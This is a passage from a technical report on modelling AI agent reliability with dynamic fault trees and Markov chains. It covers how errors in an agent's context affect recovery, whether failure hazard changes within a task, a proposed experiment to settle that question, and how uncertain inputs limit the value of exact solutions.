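A harness can easily count records, but it usually has no correct answer to compare with an agent's beliefs about a large codebase. The results also come from one small model and a very simple counter.

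### What the context says about an error

Two contexts with the same error can lead to different risks. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. They edited the agent's history, left the grid unchanged, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished entries ended up right:

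| Edit to the history | Entries that ended up right |
|---|---|
| None, apart from filler | 50% |
| A note with no information | 51% |
| A note that names the error and gives the right value | 66% |
| The agent's action rewritten as if it had entered the right value | 44% |

The models did worse with the rewritten history than with the original, even though the rewritten history shows no error. A chain that counted visible errors would predict the opposite. The experiment doesn't show exactly why the models did worse, because the helpful note and the rewritten action differ in several ways, including who appears to have written them.

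In a second experiment, the researchers independently varied whether a database change had taken effect and whether the agent's history reported success. The share of completed tasks was:

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |

A report of success helped if it was true and hurt if it was false. Six of the eight models tested clearly showed this interaction. The two reports also differed in wording, which may explain part of the difference.

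A chain may therefore need to track whether each fact is true in the world and what the context says about that fact. That makes four conditions per fact, or about 16.8 million combinations for 12 facts. If the facts are interchangeable, the chain can count how many facts are in each condition, which takes only 455 states.

Such mismatches also arise when no experimenter introduces them. In the original runs on the planning task, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own history recorded as confirmed. A short window would therefore remove an error from the context but leave its consequences in the world.

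The wording of a failed action can matter as well. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents on small models often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Having the call's text in the context accounted for 83% of the effect. A chain for such an agent might need to record which call failed last.

The type of error seems to affect whether an agent recovers. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors by agents that used computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the earlier recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

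Recovery times also suggest that one recovery rate is not enough. In the desktop and browser tasks, the median recovery took two steps, but one took 78. If every error had the same constant chance of recovery at each step, the chance that any of the 600 recoveries Duan and colleagues timed would take that long would be about one in a billion. The chain would need at least two kinds of error, one with fast recovery and one with slow recovery.

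Tracking open errors need not make the Markov chain large. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) sorts tool errors into four kinds: temporary, fixable by the agent, not fixable by the agent, and ambiguous. If at most three errors of each kind are open at once, counting them takes 4⁴ = 256 states.

### The dispute over how the hazard changes

Researchers have also disagreed about whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord used METR's tests of agents on tasks that take people different lengths of time, and proposed that the hazard is constant. If it is λ per minute of human time, an agent completes a task of t minutes with probability e^(−λt), so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The agent would also be memoryless, because its risk of failing in the next minute would not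 depend on how far it had got.

Ord gave up this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data using Weibull curves. In these curves, the probability of success is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model, and typically about 0.6.

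In November 2026, Zhao showed that such curves can't reveal how the hazard changes within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 20% per step and the other half 2%. The average hazard is 11% at the first step. By the eleventh step, most of the runs still going are on easy tasks, and the average has fallen to 4%, although no task's hazard has changed. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

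METR describes success with the curve 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls. Zhao also proved, more generally, that any k of at least β can produce exactly this curve if task difficulty varies in the right way. When β is below 1, the hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Suppose a task has difficulty Z, and one run succeeds with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k). If runs are independent once the task is fixed, two runs both succeed with probability

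(e^(−Z(t/s)^k))² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k)t/s)^k).

The probability that two runs both succeed on a task equals the probability that one run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is the same at every difficulty, so it also applies to the average over all tasks. For example, suppose two runs both succeed on 48% of one-hour tasks. If one run succeeds on 48% of two-hour tasks, the factor is 2, so k is 1 and the hazard is constant. If one run succeeds on 48% of four-hour tasks, k is 0.5 and the hazard falls. If one run succeeds on 48% of 85-minute tasks, k is 2 and the hazard rises.

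Zhao estimated this factor from METR's data. No model had a 95% interval entirely above 2, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the intervals were entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches:

| Model | Length factor, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15–1.70) |
| o3 | 1.31 (1.13–1.70) |
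| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09–1.45) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12–1.73) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02–1.52) |

The newer release gave a less consistent result. Three of the five frontier models that Zhao could test this way had intervals below 2. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, but only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten frontier models had an interval below 2.

The evidence against a falling hazard depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't test:

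- Runs of one task are independent. If they share some other influence, they agree more often, which makes the factor too small and the hazard seem to rise.
- The distribution of difficulty, apart from length, is the same for short and long tasks.
- The curve that METR uses has the right shape.
- A task that takes a person one hour is like the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. A four-hour task might have a constant hazard per minute that is twice that of a one-hour task. Zhao's method would then show a rising hazard, although the risk never rises within either task.

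### A changing hazard is not a long memory

Even if the hazard changes, the chain may need few extra states. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose that at each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 10%, and a contaminated run becomes clean with probability 30% or fails with probability 20% (invented numbers). The hazard is 0% at the first step, 2.0% at the second, 2.9% at the third and 3.2% at the fourth, and levels off at 3.5%, even though the chain has only three states and its transition probabilities never change.

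If the hazard depends only on how long the run has lasted, a step-by-step solver can use different probabilities at each step. In Serval's ledger, for example, the model made more mistakes in recognising repeated codes after step 200, partly because repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier occurred only late in the run. The task fixed those distances in advance, so the step number is enough to represent their effect.

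A solver that requires constant rates can approximate a rising hazard with a series of phases, as it would for an ageing component. Matching the mean and variance of a Weibull distribution takes about four phases if the shape parameter k is 2, and about nine if k is 3.3, which is Zhao's estimate for GPT-5. If the hazard falls, conditioning on a few levels of difficulty may be enough.

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses an unobserved state that changes gradually between tasks. The next outcome depends only on this state, which summarizes the entire past. This assumption keeps the model small, but an engineer would have to test it for a particular agent.

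Conversely, a constant error rate doesn't rule out a long memory. Suppose each of the first 30 steps goes wrong independently with probability 10%, and each of the next 30 goes wrong exactly when the step 30 places earlier did. The error rate is 10% at every step, but after step 30 a chain that follows the run needs a separate state for every possible set of errors in the first 30 steps, which is over a billion states. So whether the average hazard rises or falls isn't enough to tell us if an exact solution is possible.

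### An experiment that would settle the question

Existing tests mostly check whether adding a few earlier steps improves predictions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) predicted an agent's next state correctly 75.3% of the time from the current state, 81.6% from the last two and 83.6% from the last three. Yet using two states instead of one made its safety monitor no better at detecting violations. The order test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* also compares one state with two. Neither approach would reliably detect the effect of a fact from 50 steps earlier, and errors often surface long after they begin.

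Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly at several lengths and injecting errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) comes close to the first part by testing several task lengths with three runs at each. In simulated physical tasks, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest. Three runs are too few to estimate how the hazard changes within one task.

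A better experiment could use tasks whose results can be checked along the way, such as updating 80 files, and cut them after 10, 20, 40 and 80 files. The agent would get the same instructions each time, so that it didn't plan differently for a shorter task. If it succeeded on 90%, 81% and 66% of runs at the first three lengths, its hazard on that task would be constant. The researchers would have to estimate the hazard for each task before averaging, or differences in difficulty could again make it seem to fall. The experiment wouldn't need Zhao's most doubtful assumption, because the shorter versions would be the beginnings of the longer one.

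The researchers would then freeze runs partway through, make some facts in the context false, and let the agent continue. In a check with scripted actions, Pakhomov and colleagues restored all 200 test states of the planning task so exactly that repeated continuations ended identically.

For each possible summary of the past, the researchers would compare two histories that the summary treats as the same. With 12 facts of three kinds, four of each, the comparisons could be:

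| What the chain remembers | States | Two histories to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | 1 | No false fact, or one |
| How many facts are false | 13 | The same number, but of different kinds |
| How many of each kind are false | 125 | The same number of each kind, but different facts |
| Which facts are false | 4,096 | The same false facts, introduced in a different order |
| The order in which they became false | About 1.3 billion | The same order, but different wording |

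If the two histories lead to different failure rates, the summary leaves out something that affects failure, and the researchers move on to the next row. They should compare how often the whole continuation fails, because an error of 0.1 percentage points per step can add up to 4 points over 40 steps.

Each history needs about 290 independent continuations to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 30%. All five comparisons would take about 2,900 continuations, slightly more than the 2,552 that Pakhomov and colleagues ran in their first experiment.

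The current value of a good summary must also be enough to predict its next value. If the chain counts false facts, for example, the next count should be predictable without knowing any earlier counts. A suitable test appears in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, which estimates a matrix of one-step transition probabilities and another of two-step probabilities. If the summary is Markov, the second matrix should equal the square of the first, apart from sampling error.

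If a count of each kind passed these tests, persistent context would add little computation to an exact solution. If the chain instead had to track which individual facts were false, 12 facts would still be manageable, but 40 would need up to 1.1 trillion states. The engineer would then have to limit what the agent carries forward, find independent groups of facts, or simulate.

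## Does an exact answer matter when the tree and its rates are uncertain?

An exact solution avoids the sampling error of a simulation, but it can't correct a wrong tree or wrong failure rates. One could therefore argue that the choice between solving and simulating hardly matters, because nobody knows the right tree or rates for an agent. Nobody appears to have argued this about dynamic fault trees of agents, but researchers who model other AI risks have made most of the supporting points.

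In its guidance on risk assessment, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) distinguishes between parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. In the example with six basic events, parameter uncertainty includes not knowing how often the base model misreads a task. Model uncertainty includes not knowing whether a priority-AND gate correctly represents the reviewer. Completeness uncertainty comes from failures missing from the tree.

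### Failures that nobody can list in advance

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It covers catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks carried out with AI, and some kinds of loss of control, rather than agents that fail at their tasks. But its main objection to classical risk assessment, which includes fault trees, applies to agents too. Classical methods assume that engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail. This is reasonable for a reactor with well-understood parts, but a language model works in open-ended situations, and its wrong answers can look right. Jackson and colleagues conclude that current methods can't handle the number of variables or the way they interact over time.

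Jackson and colleagues also criticise most current models for assuming that uncertain parameters are uncorrelated, which they say is rarely justified. Five uncertain parameters form 10 pairs that may be correlated, and ten form 45. In the example, if the base model is worse than the engineer thinks, the workers and the reviewer probably both fail more often than expected, so the engineer's errors in estimating their failure rates would add up instead of cancelling out.

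Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data could support complex models, and warned that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. This is a problem for dynamic fault trees because they need failure rates over time, while a static tree needs only one probability per event.

Jackson and colleagues still recommend estimating risks numerically, by building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Even when two models give different estimates of a risk, the same countermeasure may reduce it most in both.

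### How published AI risk models get their numbers

The most detailed published models come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Malcolm Murray, who led this work, also co-wrote the workshop paper.

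Each model multiplies four quantities to get the expected damage per year: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. An attempt has up to 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The attacker must succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded.

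Most of the inputs are expert judgements. For a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had AI systems of various abilities. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, so for the other eight models the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. When they tried both methods on the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the language model's.

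The program draws a value for each input from a distribution fitted to one expert's estimates, then calculates the exact result for those values. It repeats this many times to get a range of results. According to the method paper, the randomness represents only uncertainty about the inputs, not chance in how individual attacks turn out. Murray and colleagues considered Markov models, but noted that these have large state spaces and need parameters that are rarely observed.

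These models support the view that inputs matter more than solvers. In an attack with 14 steps, increasing each step's probability of success from 80% to 90% raises the attack's probability of success from 4.4% to 22.9%. An analyst cannot use a solver to determine which figure is right. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Jackson and colleagues discuss one other leading proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which would use a large Bayesian network to judge whether a risk has become unacceptable. The network could represent more of the dependence between variables, but its probability tables can grow exponentially, and a standard network can't contain feedback loops. Experts would also have to supply many of the network's numbers.

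### The example with an uncertain share of misread tasks

In the example with a common cause, the top event had a probability of 0.65% on ordinary tasks and 28.0% on tasks that the base model misreads. If q is the share of misread tasks, the overall probability is

0.0065 + 0.273q.

The calculation assumed that q was 5% and gave a top-event probability of 2.0%. If q could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, that probability could be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.4%.

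Sampling error is small compared with the range from 0.9% to 3.4%. With 100,000 simulated runs at a failure probability of 2%, the relative standard error is 2.2%, so the estimate would usually be between 1.93% and 2.11%. An exact solver would remove this error but leave the wider range almost unchanged.

Measuring q takes far more effort than running the simulation for longer. If an engineer checks 200 tasks and finds that the model misread 10, the 95% interval for q is 2.4% to 9.0%, which puts the probability of the top event between 1.3% and 3.1%. If the engineer checked 2,000 tasks and the model misread 100, the top event's range would be 1.8% to 2.3%, still about three times as wide as the range from the simulation's sampling error. Both ranges assume that the engineer knows all the failure rates exactly.

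The three-model system that reads hazard statements gives a similar result with real data. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated the majority vote's failure probability without simulating any votes, but their range was still 2.6 percentage points wide with the share of easy substances fixed at 20%. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range widened to 3.8 points.

### What an exact solution is still good for

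If the inputs are uncertain, the analyst has to recalculate the answer many times with different values. An exact solver makes this easier and also lets the analyst compare improvements. The table shows the probability of the top event after halving one input at a time, for three possible shares of misread tasks. When that input is a failure rate, it is halved on both ordinary and misread tasks.

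| Change | 1% misread | 5% misread | 10% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93% | 2.02% | 3.39% |
| Halve the reviewer's failure rate | 0.55% | 1.16% | 1.93% |
| Halve the share of misread tasks | 0.79% | 1.34% | 2.02% |
| Halve the workers' failure rates | 0.54% | 1.60% | 2.92% |
| Halve the search tools' failure rates | 0.84% | 1.93% | 3.30% |

A better reviewer is the best improvement, or practically tied for best, in all three columns. The engineer can therefore choose what to work on without knowing the share of misread tasks, even though the probability of failure varies by a factor of almost four.

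A simulation could get most of this table right, but small effects would be hard to detect. When the agent misreads 5% of tasks, better search tools lower the probability by 0.09 percentage points. The difference between two separate simulations of 100,000 runs each has a standard error of 0.06 points. The analyst could reduce this error by using the same random numbers in both simulations, so that they differ only in runs where the tools matter.

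Larger trees are also manageable. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates*, draw sets of failure rates at random and solve the Markov chain for each set. One test case is a fault tree of a railway crossing with 21 uncertain parameters and 8,401 states. Solving it for 100 sets of rates took 75 seconds, or about 2 seconds when they accepted bounds within 1% of each other. They used the 100 solutions to calculate a range for the failure probability at 25 points in time. They guaranteed with 90% confidence that the range would cover about 89% of further sets of rates, and in a test it covered about 95%. The guarantee holds only if the real rates come from the distribution the analyst assumed.

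Instead of a distribution, the analyst may have only a lower and an upper limit for each input. With AND, OR and voting gates, the analyst can solve the tree once with all failure probabilities at their lower limits and once with all at their upper limits, because more failures below a gate can never make the gate less likely to fail. This shortcut is unsafe with a priority-AND gate. On misread tasks, the agents' module fails with probability 26.6% if each worker's failure rate is 1, 29.4% if it is 1.5, and 27.9% if it is 2. Faster worker failures make it more likely that two workers fail during the run, but also leave the reviewer less time to fail first. The analyst therefore has to try values between the limits, which again means solving the tree many times.

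The limits can also be too wide if the calculation ignores the fact that two terms depend on the same input. For example, the shares of misread and ordinary tasks must add up to 100%, so they can't both be at their upper limits. *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach To Quantifying Reliability Bounds* describes a way to track such links, which narrowed the final range by 22.7% in a fault tree of corrosion damage.

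Exact solving matters most when failures are rare. If a system fails only when four independent components all fail, each with probability 1%, its failure probability is 10^−8, and 100,000 simulated runs would almost certainly contain no failures. But uncertainty about the inputs also matters more here. If each component's probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the result could be anywhere from 6 × 10^−10 to 1.6 × 10^−7, a factor of 256. An exact solver therefore helps by giving an answer where plain simulation gives none, but a rare-event simulation with a 10% error would serve just as well, because the uncertainty from the inputs is much larger than that error.

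### Exact answers from the wrong tree

The table of improvements ranks only the components in the tree. An engineer could easily have left out the content filter that Wang and colleagues found, because existing lists of failure symptoms have no category for it. If a missing branch like this caused 1% of runs to fail, the true failure probability in the example would be 3.0%, but the exact solution would still give 2.0%.

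SaferAI's models have the same weakness. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term, the probability that an event happens for a reason outside the model. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they haven't included every path to a successful attack. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help people choose between countermeasures, but it can't show that a system is safe enough.

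Insisting on an exact answer can also make the model worse, because an engineer whose tree is too large to solve may remove links between components until it can be solved. In the example, leaving out the common cause gave a failure probability of 1.1% instead of 2.0%. A simulation of the full model with only 1,000 runs would have a relative standard error of 22%, but its estimate would still be closer to the true value than the simplified model's answer about 97% of the time.

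Simplifying a tree can be reasonable even when the aim isn't to make it easier to solve. Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would change the rest of the attack, partly because experts find simple questions easier to answer. The danger is that nobody checks whether the dependencies they left out mattered.

Giving several teams the same system to model can show how much a result depends on such choices. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams modelled dependent failures in the backup water supply of a German nuclear reactor. Nobody appears to have run a similar exercise for an AI agent.

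### A check with held-out runs

An engineer can test a simplified model by predicting how often components fail together, then comparing the predictions with runs not used to build the model. Tunctürk and colleagues instead calculated the vote's failure probability from the same runs in which they observed the votes, so they call the comparison a consistency check.

For the six-event example, the engineer would set aside 400 tasks typical of the agent's work and run each once. After each run, the engineer would grade all three workers' versions and give the reviewer a planted error to see if it still catches mistakes.

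The engineer would write down the predictions in advance:

| What happens in the run | Without the common cause | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least two workers are wrong and the reviewer has failed, in any order | 1.5%, or about 6 runs | 3.8%, or about 15 runs |
| Top event | 1.1%, or about 4 runs | 2.0%, or about 8 runs |

Counting joint failures is a better test for the common cause than using only the top event. The chance of seeing 11 or more joint failures is less than 5% if the simplified model is right and almost 90% if the common cause is real. A similar test that used only the top event would detect the common cause about 40% of the time.

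If the simplified model fails the test, the engineer has to put the dependence back, even if that means simulating the tree. If it passes, the test has covered only joint failures common enough to show up in 400 runs. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear.

The same runs can reveal missing branches. The engineer would try to trace every failed run to a path in the tree and count those that fit none. If there were none among the 400 runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failures from outside the tree would still be 0.75%, more than a third of the calculated 2.0%. For this kind of uncertainty, the NRC's guidance includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action. For an agent, this would mean continuing to trace failures after deployment and adding a branch whenever a failure doesn't fit the tree.
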